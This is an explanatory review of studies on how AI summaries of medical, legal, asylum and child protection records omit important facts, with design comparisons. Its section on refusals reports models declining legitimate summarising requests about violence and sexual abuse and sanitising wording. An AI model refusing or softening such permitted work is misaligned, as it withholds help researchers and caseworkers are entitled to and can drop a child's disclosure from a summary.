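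Researchers are looking for errors more often. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026), a later review, found that 16 of 32 newer studies analysed failures, but still only one analysed the risk to patients in a structured way.

After reviewing 216 publications, Khoruzhaya and colleagues wrote a checklist of what studies of medical summaries should report. It has an item on checking outputs for hallucinations, but it includes keeping critical information only as one of several optional measures. Researchers who follow the checklist could therefore publish a careful hallucination rate without an omission rate.

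The existing harm ratings are also estimates of what could happen if nobody corrected the error. They don't measure how often patients were harmed because a doctor acted on an incomplete summary.

### Clinicians leave facts out too

*Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) used film of 135 surgical ward rounds at two South Australian hospitals to compare what the team said with what the most junior doctor wrote down. Of 1,230 points that could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, the notes left out 28.3% and recorded another 4.1% wrongly. Individual junior doctors' accuracy ranged from 36% to 89%, and those with more experience did no better.

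The difference between the 28.3% and the 20% that Anderson and colleagues found does not show that software takes better notes. The junior doctors were working on busy wards, while the software listened to recordings in a quiet room, and the two teams defined important facts differently. A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same task, with the same reviewers judging the results.

For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven GPs invented 70 patient records, each with ten contacts over at least two years. GPT-4 and one of the GPs each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other GPs rated both versions. The raters scored the human summaries slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10 against 7.00), but judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information.

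The GPs rated how far they agreed with statements about each summary, rather than counting missing facts against a list. They also guessed correctly whether a person or GPT-4 had written the summary about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores. They agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information for 92% of the human versions and 41% of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 seems to have omitted less partly because it was less selective. Including more information works when summarising ten GP contacts, but would be much harder with ten years of case notes.

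Other direct comparisons favoured people:

- In one of their 18 experiments, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes. These had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The paper's claim that its best prompts beat human note-taking relies on error rates from a different study, with different reviewers.
- Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested notes that pass emergency patients to a hospital ward. Three doctors rated the notes for 50 patients. In 8.7% of their ratings of the model's notes, missing information posed a risk at the second most serious of five levels. None of their ratings of doctors' notes did. The model was a small one from 2023, and another program had already cut the source text down to fit.
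- Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited the AI drafts less than the human ones, but senior doctors found more errors in them. The reported errors were inaccuracies, so the pilot doesn't directly show which drafts omitted more.

Model summaries sometimes omit less than a clinician's and sometimes more, depending on the model, the task and how much the summary has to leave out. Clinicians' notes are themselves a poor standard of completeness. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers commonly use as reference answers, and every one differed materially from its transcript, mostly because facts were missing.

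### Newer models and facts about family life

No published omission count appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested were on sale this summer, but their makers don't reveal which models and versions they use. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and most of the other figures come from GPT-4. Current models handle long texts far better and probably overlook fewer facts. They may still leave out facts they treat as unimportant, which is worth measuring separately because GPT-4 improved only slightly on GPT-3.5.

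None of these studies counted safeguarding or psychiatric facts separately either. The summary that left out the overdose concern is a single example. Older research on notes written by people gives some reason to expect that social information will be left out more often than clinical measurements. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings of the same appointments. The records contained 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of advice about smoking and 29% of counselling about alcohol.

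Whether a psychosocial issue is fully recorded may also depend on who raises it. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, reviewers compared notes with recordings of 49 appointments at clinics for US veterans. Most notes left out part of the discussion, except when the clinician had raised a psychosocial issue. Such issues were less likely to be fully recorded when the patient raised them, as a mother might by mentioning her partner's temper while asking about a rash.

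## What do evaluations of legal and asylum case summaries show?

Records of lawsuits and asylum claims resemble child protection files more closely than patients' charts do, because several people with different interests contribute to them, the facts are often in dispute, and someone has to make a decision at the end. In a 2026 test on American lawsuits, twelve models left out between 41% and 62% of the details that experts had included in their own summaries. Specialists checking AI summaries of asylum interviews for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, failed 22% of a recent sample, but the Home Office has not published how many left out an important fact.

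Models were much worse at this kind of summarising a few years ago. In a 2024 trial for Australia's securities regulator, assessors marked summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Summaries written by staff received 81% of the available marks, and those by Meta's Llama 2 received 47%.

### The 26-item legal checklist

In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with legal experts on a checklist for summaries of lawsuits, which took the experts more than ten hours to write. The checklist's 26 items include the filing date, the parties, the judge's name, what each side wants, the court's rulings, any appeals, the terms of any settlement and the facts behind the claim.

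To score a summary, the researchers have a language model note the information the summary contains on each item, or "N/A" if there is none. They do the same with a legal expert's summary of the same case. An LLM judge (a second model that assesses the first one's output) then compares the two sets of notes item by item, using the expert's summary as the standard for which facts should be included.

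The legal task is one of eleven in ExpertLongBench, which also covers clinical notes, financial reports and protein descriptions. The best model's F1 score averaged only 26.8% across all eleven tasks, so this isn't a score for legal summaries alone. Ruan and colleagues also found that models produced content for over 67% of the checklist items, though often inaccurately. Such a summary can look complete because most headings have a line under them. A summary of baby Sam's file could have a "health" line about his missed immunisations and still leave out the bruise.

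### Scoring one item

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) kept the 26 items but changed the scoring, because 76% of the extracted items had more than one value. For example, a lawsuit may have a dozen rulings.

In an invented case, foster children sue a state over their care. The 60 court documents include orders in which the judge refuses to dismiss the case, requires monthly visits to each child, lets the children sue on behalf of others, and awards legal fees. An expert's summary includes all four rulings. A model's summary omits the monthly visits and the legal fees, but includes an extended deadline that the expert left out as too minor.

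1. The scoring model lists the rulings in each summary, with the words that support each one. It finds three in the model's summary and four in the expert's.
2. It matches the lists and finds two rulings in both.
3. Precision is 2/3, because two of the model's three rulings match the expert's. Recall is 2/4, because the model included two of the expert's four. Combined, they give an F1 score of 4/7, or 0.57.

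ExpertLongBench's all-or-nothing rule would give the summary no credit for the item. Gavel's partial credit is more informative, but it gives the order for monthly visits no more weight than the award of fees. Items with a single value score 1 if the two summaries agree, 0.5 if one has only part of the other's information, and 0 if they differ.

The extended deadline lowers precision even though the judge did extend it. Precision in Gavel therefore measures agreement with the expert, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of a summary is false. In Sam's example, precision measured whether the file supported each statement.

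### What Gavel found

The 100 cases came from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website whose legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary. Most dated from 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Two of the 100 were about child welfare. Dou and colleagues sorted the cases into five groups of 20 by length and tested six open models and six commercial ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows their results, except for the case lengths, which are approximate conversions from tokens.

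| Case length (words) | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall, Claude Opus 4.1 | Recall, Gemma 3 27B | Words in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary | Words in expert's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 64% | 65% | 62% | 50% | 405 | 470 |
| 48,000 | 58% | 63% | 58% | 44% | 426 | 745 |
| 96,000 | 58% | 64% | 55% | 40% | 475 | 745 |
| 190,000 | 49% | 55% | 46% | 32% | 515 | 1,126 |
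| 380,000 | 48% | 51% | 42% | 24% | 560 | 1,339 |

Every model's instructions defined all 26 items. An agency therefore can't assume that a model will include earlier referrals just because the prompt asks for them.

The cases in the first row are closest in length to the Toronto agency's case notes. The lower rows are more relevant to files that run to many volumes or have long reports attached. As cases got longer, recall fell and the models' summaries became shorter relative to the experts'. The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only 38% more. Some of the lost recall probably comes from this brevity. Summary length doesn't explain all of it, though, because GPT-5 wrote 840 words on the longest cases and had the same recall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote 536.

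Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score because more of what it wrote matched the experts' choices, but Flash had the highest recall, at 59% compared with Pro's 55%. An agency that chose the model with the best overall score would therefore have chosen one that left out more than Flash did.

For ten of the twelve models, precision was higher than recall, usually by ten points or more. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to omission than hallucination. This is plausible and consistent with the medical counts, but these scores can't distinguish a hallucination from a true detail that the expert left out.

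The scoring model also makes mistakes. Four law-literate undergraduates corrected lists of checklist items drawn from the experts' summaries, and their lists had an agreement score of 84. The best model for scoring reached 72 against those lists. Some of the facts that Gavel counts as missing may therefore have been in the summaries. The models in the test all date from 2025 and newer ones are considerably stronger, so the percentages probably understate how well a tool bought today would perform.

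### The facts that models missed most often

Models did well on facts that every case has. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name. The five best models all scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and monitoring (reports on whether a defendant is obeying the court). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on three settlement items.

Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are rough. Dou and colleagues' explanation is that the parties' names recur throughout the documents, while a settlement is rare and usually comes near the end. The researchers also cut text from the end of each document when a case was too long for a model, which may have removed some of these facts.

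Child protection files contain similar facts. An old referral can appear just once among hundreds of routine entries, and the files on a child's older siblings are a little like a lawsuit's related cases. The comparisons are not exact, but old referrals and information about siblings are among the facts that practice reviews found professionals had lost.

The models could often find the missing facts when they extracted information chunk by chunk. In this method, software splits the case into pieces of about 12,000 words and gives them to the model in date order. The model updates a running list for each checklist item after each piece. Average recall rose by 28 percentage points over the top five models' summaries, from roughly 47% to 75%. It rose by 46 points for related cases and 37 for settlements.

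This comparison makes chunk-by-chunk extraction look better than it is, because the method's output is a list with no length limit, which someone still has to turn into a summary. The method also extracts too much, and a wrong entry tends to stay on the list once it has been added.

Dou and colleagues also built an agent, a model that decides for itself which documents to open. It can list the documents, search them for words or patterns, read up to 10,000 tokens at a time, and fill in the checklist. It must copy out the supporting text and its location for every entry. The researchers compared three ways of filling in the checklist from the documents, using the experts' summaries as the standard:

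| Method | Model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case at once, one question per item | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 |
| Agents, one per item | Qwen3 30B | 43.5 |
| Chunk by chunk, one question per item | Qwen3 30B | 38.8 |

The agents processed 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and 59% fewer than the chunk-by-chunk method, which makes them cheaper. They had higher precision but lower recall than the other methods. When the agents ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20b, most of their actions were searches, which can miss a fact recorded in unexpected words.

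For finding lost risk indicators, the chunk-by-chunk method's tendency to list irrelevant entries is the more acceptable fault, despite its lower F1 score, because a social worker can delete those entries but can't restore an injury that the software never found.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises one document, the transcript of a claimant's interview, so it does not have to connect information across many documents. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The group campaigns against the use of AI in these decisions and obtained much of the public information about the tool.

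The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of an AI tool in two offices. In the first eight weeks, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In a second phase, 45 used it and 15 did not. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

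Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or lacking information. The evaluation has no separate figure for missing information. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister then responsible repeated the combined figure in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026).

The screening also weakens the pilot's other findings. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, but the decision-makers had seen only summaries that specialists had already approved. Even so, 23% of users, probably six of the 26 whose survey responses the Home Office analysed, were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries were also harder to check because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple.

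*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for the campaigners Open Rights Group, argues that the Home Office should have measured how far the tools identified or disregarded the facts material to a claim. That would have come close to measuring recall.

#### What "failed" meant

Norris told Parliament that the summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Both can be true, because a caseworker can read the transcript without comparing it with the summary.

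By the end of July, Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries from live use. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%), according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The published figures don't account for the other 19. A second review covered 56 summaries that specialists had failed or flagged, and 30 failed again.

Illingworth quotes the Home Office as explaining that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

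Suppose a claimant describes her political activity, her arrest and her torture in custody, and the summary covers only the first two. One specialist might pass the summary as accurate and useful for getting to know the case, while another might fail it as not useful because it omits the torture. The share of summaries with a serious omission could therefore be higher or lower than 22%. The Home Office has relevance scores for its sample and could publish them.

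Open Rights Group contrasts the 22% failure rate with the pilot's 9%. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) notes that the group itself found the procedure for failing a summary unclear. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the plausible range for the failure rate would be about 17% to 28%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, and the later specialists applied a different test, so the two percentages don't show whether the tool got worse or by how much.

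The group also objects that 203 is only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. This criticism is weaker, because the reliability of a random sample depends mainly on how many summaries it contains, and 203 is enough for a useful estimate. How the specialists chose the summaries and what they counted as a failure matter more. The specialists also seem to have found far more failures than caseworkers reported, as Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months.

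In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner decided that the Home Office could withhold information about the pilot's evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the department has since committed to publishing updated evaluations, so more detail may come out.

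### How far a checklist would help with welfare files

The main advantage of a checklist is that it makes missing information easy to see. Suppose an agency's checklist had an item for injuries, with the child's stage of development, the explanation and any medical opinion. For the first summary of Sam's file, the whole item would be blank. A new worker who had never opened the file would notice the gap, but she would need to check the file to find out whether Sam had no injuries or the summary had omitted one.

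Adapting the method to a new subject doesn't take long. When Dou and colleagues tried their agent on medical research reviews, a biology undergraduate wrote a 29-item checklist based on existing guidelines in eight hours.

Legal checklists work well partly because courts have standard procedures. Every lawsuit has a filing date, and lawyers know in advance that the terms of a settlement will matter. But a risk indicator in a child protection record may be something that nobody thought to list. For example, a note that a mother has stopped letting the grandmother visit could be the first sign that a new partner is isolating the family.

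Even for lawsuits, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the 26 checklist items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Models rarely chose the same ones. The best F1 score on these unlisted facts was 17, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7 on them and 59 on the checklist. Some of the unlisted facts were minor, such as that a case had closed, and two experts might not have chosen the same ones either. Still, an agency that scored only the listed items could give a good score to a tool that regularly left out unusual facts.

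Using expert summaries as the standard, as Gavel does, is also risky in child protection. Munro found that professionals favour vivid and recent facts and overlook others, so an experienced social worker's summary might omit an old but decisive referral. A model would then lose no marks for leaving out the same referral. A fact inventory made directly from the file avoids this problem if whoever makes it reads the whole file.

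Campaigners want the Home Office to show asylum claimants the summaries of their interviews, which it doesn't do now. This remedy would also work less well for children. Claimants know what they said and have good reason to point out a missing fact. Parents who saw a summary of their child's file could correct false statements and add strengths that the model had left out, such as the parenting sessions that Sam's mother attended. But a parent who had caused the bruise would have no reason to mention that it was missing, and Sam is too young to do so.

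## Why do language models leave facts out, and which designs lose fewer?

A summary can omit a fact because the software never passed it to the language model, because the model dropped it while condensing the text, or because the instructions left no room for it. In tests on medical records, models answered more questions correctly when they received the whole record, or passages picked by a good search, than when they worked from a short summary written earlier. No published study appears to have run that comparison on child protection files, and most of the evidence about causes also comes from other fields.

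On 30 March, the health visitor recorded that Baby Sam had a bruise, how his mother explained it, and that he could not yet roll. The new social worker needs all three facts.

### Pages that never reach the model

Suppose the health visitor wrote her note by hand and her service sent the council a scan. A scan is a picture, so software has to convert it to text before a text-only model can use it. If the conversion fails, the model receives a blank page or garbled text, although the council's system still lists the document. Photographs, drawings and audio recordings raise the same problem. Many current models accept images, but they can use them only if the summary tool passes them on.

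This is an inference from how the software works, because no published test seems to show how much of a welfare file a summary tool fails to read. Medical researchers describe a related loss, in which some tools cut off a record that exceeds the model's limit. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) treats this as a realistic set-up, in which recent notes take priority and very long records may lose their earlier history. In a child protection file, that history may include the removal of a previous child.

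A simple remedy is for the tool to list every document in the file, with its page count and the number of words extracted from it. If a three-page scan yielded only eleven words, a person should open it. The list would also show whether the tool had included a sibling's file or cut off the early years.

### Passages the search does not return

A retrieval tool compares a query with each passage in the file, by shared words or similar meaning, and passes the best matches to the model. A query about injuries closely matches "Bruise 2 cm across on left cheek". It matches "Mark seen by HV, mum says toy, will monitor" less closely, so the search may rank that note too low to pass it on. If the software has split the health visitor's entry into two passages, it may also return the description of the bruise without the sentence about rolling.

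*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that failed searches will hold back medical AI tools more than false statements will. Readers can't follow a source link to a missing fact, and developers can't easily measure what a search misses, because someone would have to read every document to know what it should have found. Search has also improved more slowly than language models. In a 2020 contest in searching Covid-19 research, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round, though newer methods were clearly better by the third.

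Search may not be the main bottleneck, because models also leave out facts they have received. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write questions and answers from real patients' hospital notes, and kept 508 pairs that passed clinicians' checks. The patients had a median of 400 notes each. Nine models answered using either the most recent notes that would fit in their input or passages that a search had found. Answers from the best combination of model and method contained 78% of the facts in the clinician-checked reference answers, and those from the worst contained 28%. Searching by meaning did at least as well as supplying the recent notes, so search was not the main obstacle for these questions.

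Those percentages somewhat understate the models' recall. Many questions had more than one valid answer, and scoring each response against the most favourable one raised recall by 12 percentage points on average. Newer models would probably also do better. Omission was still the models' main fault, since 99.2% of the facts in a sample of the answers were faithful to the records.

Omissions also depend on how many passages a search returns. In *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026), the search ranked the needed hospital visit first for 59.5% of questions, in the top five for 92.6% and in the top ten for 97.9%. A model given only the top five therefore lacked the necessary evidence for about one question in 14. The records were synthetic conversations based on real hospital data, and many questions named the exact test and date, which makes searching easier than it would be in case notes.

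A request to summarise a file is harder still, because it doesn't resemble any particular passage. The tool has to run narrower queries on topics such as injuries, alcohol and missed appointments, and these may not include one that would find a grandmother who has stopped visiting. This last point is an inference. The closest evidence from welfare text is the Toronto note about a Form 1, where a model received the note but failed to connect the form with mental health.

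An agency can reduce these losses by searching by meaning as well as by keyword, retrieving more passages than seems necessary, and keeping neighbouring sentences together. It can also skip retrieval and give the model the whole file if the file is short enough, as the average Toronto case would be.

### Long files and facts in the middle

Sam's bruise is recorded in the fourth of eight entries. In a file of 800 entries, its place in the middle could matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) recounts a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models answered best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input and worse when it was in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle".

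Newer models still show this dip in some tests. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found it in three sizes of Qwen3, and flattened it by adjusting how strongly the model attended to the middle passages. That remedy requires access to the model's internal workings, which an agency using a hosted service doesn't have. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derived the dip mathematically from the architecture of language models, and found that it deepened during the first 100 steps of training a small model. The paper leaves open whether training on facts in the middle could remove it.

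In summaries, the measured effect of a passage's position in the source is often small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) scored how closely summaries of product reviews and news matched each part of their source. Averages ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. An agency shouldn't assume that a model ignores the middle of a file, but a slight preference could still determine whether a single sentence makes it into a short summary.

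The total length of the record seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues found that models given the whole record were 13 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the longest quarter of records than on the shortest. Patients with longer records were also sicker, so length may not account for all of the difference.

Cutting off old notes more clearly reduces recall. In Cahoon and colleagues' test, some answers depended on facts more than 180,000 tokens (roughly 135,000 words) back. Recall for these answers was 16 points lower when models received as many recent notes as would fit, and 25 points lower when the researchers capped the notes at 180,000 tokens. With search, recall did not drop significantly.

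Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, found a similar pattern with small models and synthetic records of about 35,000 tokens. Given only recent admissions, Qwen3 8B answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence was in the last few admissions, but 36% when it was at least 21 admissions back. Using a mixture of passages found by search and extracted facts raised the 36% to 61%.

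None of these experiments used welfare text. Summarising a file in sections is one possible remedy for omissions from the middle, but *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that earlier attempts had varying success. Working in sections also introduces new omissions.

### Summaries made from summaries

In a staged design, the model summarises each part of the file and then combines the partial summaries into one. If a fact has a 95% chance of being kept in the first stage and a 90% chance of being kept in the second, its chance of reaching the final summary is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

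An 85.5% chance of survival may be acceptable for one fact, but neglect often shows up as a pattern of several. If a pattern consists of five such facts and the model loses each independently, the chance that all five survive is 0.855⁵, or about 46%. Real losses are unlikely to be independent. If all five facts are missed appointments, a model that gives these little weight may drop them all. In the extreme case where the facts always survive or disappear together, the reader sees the whole pattern 85.5% of the time and none of it 14.5% of the time.

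Splitting the file can also hide why a fact matters. If one model receives only April's entries and another only June's, each has a record of one missed appointment, which looks minor on its own. The models may leave both appointments out of their summaries before a later stage combines the months.

A rolling summary can lose facts at every update. *ReLMem* (2026) describes one for medical records, in which a model writes each new summary from the previous summary and the latest visit, without rereading the earlier notes. If each update keeps 98% of the old facts, a fact from the first visit has a 67% chance of still being there after 20 updates (0.98²⁰). The oldest facts go through the most rewrites, so this design is poorly suited to cases like Sara Sharif's, in which the important history was ten years old.

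These probabilities are invented, but researchers have observed losses between stages. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. In the best runs, the models' first lists covered all 11 themes that human researchers had identified. After software grouped the thousands of items on those lists and a model named the groups, only four of the 11 themes remained.

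Compression can also keep two facts but lose the connection between them. Wang and colleagues took 19 synthetic records and added a sentence to each that linked a test result to a medical problem. Software then condensed the records, and the researchers asked four models about the link. The models recovered none of the 19 links from summaries of about 375 words, and at most one when using either of two programs that stored extracted facts or short notes. The condensed versions usually still contained the test result.

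With only nineteen cases, a true survival rate of up to about 15% could still produce a score of zero. But the finding is directly relevant to Sam, because a summary could mention a bruise and, elsewhere, his normal development without giving the reader a reason to connect them. An agency could tell its model to treat the injury, the child's developmental stage and the explanation as one item that later steps must copy without rewriting. Ordinary software could count the missed appointments. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on child protection files.

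### Choosing what to keep

A model may leave an entry out of its summary even when it receives the whole entry. Models tend to generate likely text, and summaries usually mention a family's composition, the services involved and the latest visit. A bruise that one person mentioned once is more likely to be left out because less of the surrounding text relates to it.

Legal opinions provide some evidence that models omit more when important material is sparse. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, tested eight models on Canadian judgments. Sentences stating an issue, a reason or a conclusion made up 7.7% of the judgments' text but 66.5% of the human summaries. The best model's summaries covered about 68% of the facts in those sentences, compared with 99% for the human ones. In scientific articles, where important sentences were much more common, the best model scored 80% and the human summaries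 84%. However, the two kinds of document also differ in other ways, and the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Repetition is a poor guide to importance. Lin and colleagues tested whether simple features of a sentence in hospital notes could predict whether doctors had included its content in their own summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the number of times a sentence recurred scored 0.506 and its position in the record scored 0.537. A model that favoured repeated text would therefore be using a feature almost unrelated to what doctors chose. The evidence that models do favour repeated text is weaker, and rests partly on Dou and colleagues' explanation of why legal summaries kept the parties' names and left out settlements.

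Models can also leave out untypical facts. When Cahoon and colleagues asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two earlier episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two later admissions in which a key blood test had been normal. The omitted admissions were the ones that might have made a doctor consider another diagnosis.

In Rickman's experiment, Gemma's summaries of the same care record included different details depending on whether the record described a man or a woman. This shows a problem with how the model selects facts, but not that it favours repeated or typical ones. Naming the kinds of fact that matter should help, as it seemed to when Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 a more detailed template. For child protection, the instructions could ask for every injury, every earlier referral and anything that contradicts the current view of the family, even if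 it appears only once.

### Refusals and toned-down text

A model may refuse to process a passage because of its content. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the models refused 44% of each request on average, even though the prompts explained that researchers were asking. The models usually refused on the grounds that the survivors' accounts were too graphic. A racial slur that the men had used without hostility almost guaranteed a refusal.

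Refusal rates in that study were unrelated to how many of the human researchers' themes the models found. This is probably because many of the men described similar experiences, so a theme lost from one passage turned up in another. A child's disclosure may appear in a case file only once, so if a model refuses to process that passage, the summary could omit the disclosure.

The two Llama models were very small, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and other models refuse far less. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on summarising 100 passages from Swiss court rulings, 89% of which concerned sexual offences or minors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 14.7% of the requests, Llama 3.3 refused 7.2%, and Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Apertus refused none. The researchers had chosen the most severe passages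 they could find, so refusals should be rarer across an ordinary case file.

The result for gpt-oss-20b matters because Perron and colleagues used the same model to identify drugs in child welfare records. The DBS uses a larger version, which the Swiss researchers didn't test.

Refusals were also partly random, so a second attempt sometimes succeeded. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3, adding one sentence that identified the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate. An agency could easily add an equivalent sentence about child protection.

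If a tool sends the whole file in one request, the worker will notice a refusal because no summary appears. If the tool sends the file in pieces, a later stage may still write a fluent summary from the pieces the model didn't refuse. Suppose three pieces describe sexual abuse, and the model has a 7% chance of refusing each. The chance of losing at least one is about 20% (1 − 0.93³), and the missing piece would be among the most serious in the file.

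A single word may be enough to make a model leave facts out. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that individual words could make small models refuse harmless requests. Slurs and sexual terms had the strongest effects. Case records sometimes contain these words because good practice is to record a child's disclosure in the child's own words.

Toned-down text is harder to spot than a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that, when asked to repeat a text, gave a "neutral" summary instead, or agreed and then stopped partway through. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure how often models sanitised the court rulings, but dropped the measure because their three AI judges scored it inconsistently. In the Victorian court report, sexual behaviour became "alleged misconduct", though nobody could establish whether ChatGPT's safety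 training was the reason.

Some providers run separate filters on a model's input and output. These could presumably also block abuse records, but there seems to be no published test of this. The agency should ask its supplier which filters apply. The tool should log every passage that a filter or the model rejects, retry it once, and put a visible notice in the summary if the retry fails.

### Limits on length and tone

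A short word limit can make omissions unavoidable. If a summary has 150 words and each fact takes about 15, there is room for ten facts. If the summary is checked against a list of 25 facts, recall can't exceed 40%, however good the model is. Instructions to be concise should have the same effect, but this is an inference, as no study appears to have tested how such instructions affect summaries of welfare records.

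Longer summaries don't solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues doubled the length of their summaries to about 750 words, but the models still had trouble with questions that required values from several visits, because the summaries were written without information about which values would matter.

Many agencies also ask for strengths-based writing, which starts from what a family does well. Given that instruction, a model might open with the four parenting sessions that Sam's mother attended and reduce the bruise to "a minor injury, which his parents explained". The agency can keep the approach and still protect the facts by giving strengths their own heading and requiring summaries to describe injuries in the words of the person who saw them. It could also allow longer summaries for larger files, as the legal experts did in theirs. These remedies haven't been tested on child protection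 files either.

### How the designs compare

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested four models on 6,271 questions about the same 385 synthetic patients, changing the form of the record between tests. The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| What the model received | All questions | Test results | Treatments | Recognising that the record has no answer |
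|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 63–71% | 78–84% | 87–97% | 70–91% |
| Five visits found by search | 60–70% | 74–80% | 86–94% | 71–92% |
| Dated table of visits | 58–60% | 89–92% | 51–69% | 44–66% |
| Facts extracted by a memory program | 52–56% | 49–52% | 54–73% | 73–94% |
| Summary of about 375 words | 46–50% | 35–36% | 35–51% | 74–94% |
| Latest visit only | 42–47% | 12–16% | 14–37% | 88–99% |

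The scores measure how well a model answers questions, not how complete a summary is for a reader. The treatment questions offered four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model with the short summary did only moderately better than that. The last column also needs care, because a model that always replied "insufficient information" would score 100% on it.

#### Whole file or search

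For most child protection files, giving the model the whole file looks like the better starting point. It avoids search failures and had the highest overall accuracy with all four models. The extra cost is small for a single summary. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, Cahoon and colleagues estimated that search would save $837, or 86%, across their benchmark, which implies about $1.92 per question with the recent notes and $0.27 with search. Most of those patients' records were far longer than a typical Toronto case, so the difference per family would usually be smaller.

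A larger model isn't always worth the extra money. Given the whole record, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 71% of Wang and colleagues' questions correctly at a cost of $25.76, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 70% correctly at a cost of $106.21.

Search is more attractive for agencies that run small models on their own machines for confidentiality. In Cahoon and colleagues' test, it raised recall by 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was the weakest model when given the recent notes. Akinrele and colleagues also found that search helped small models. One of their four models, Mistral, mostly failed to produce a valid answer from the full record. Averaged over the other three, accuracy on answerable questions was 57% with the full record, 60% with searched passages and 62% with passages plus extracted facts. It was 48% with extracted facts alone and 40% with only recent admissions.

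Neither approach works well when a fact has to be pieced together from several records, such as that a family has now missed four appointments. When an answer required facts from several hospital visits, recall in Cahoon and colleagues' test was 12 points lower with the recent notes, 13 points lower with search by meaning, and 20 points lower with an agent that chose its own keyword searches.

#### Dated extraction and fixed headings

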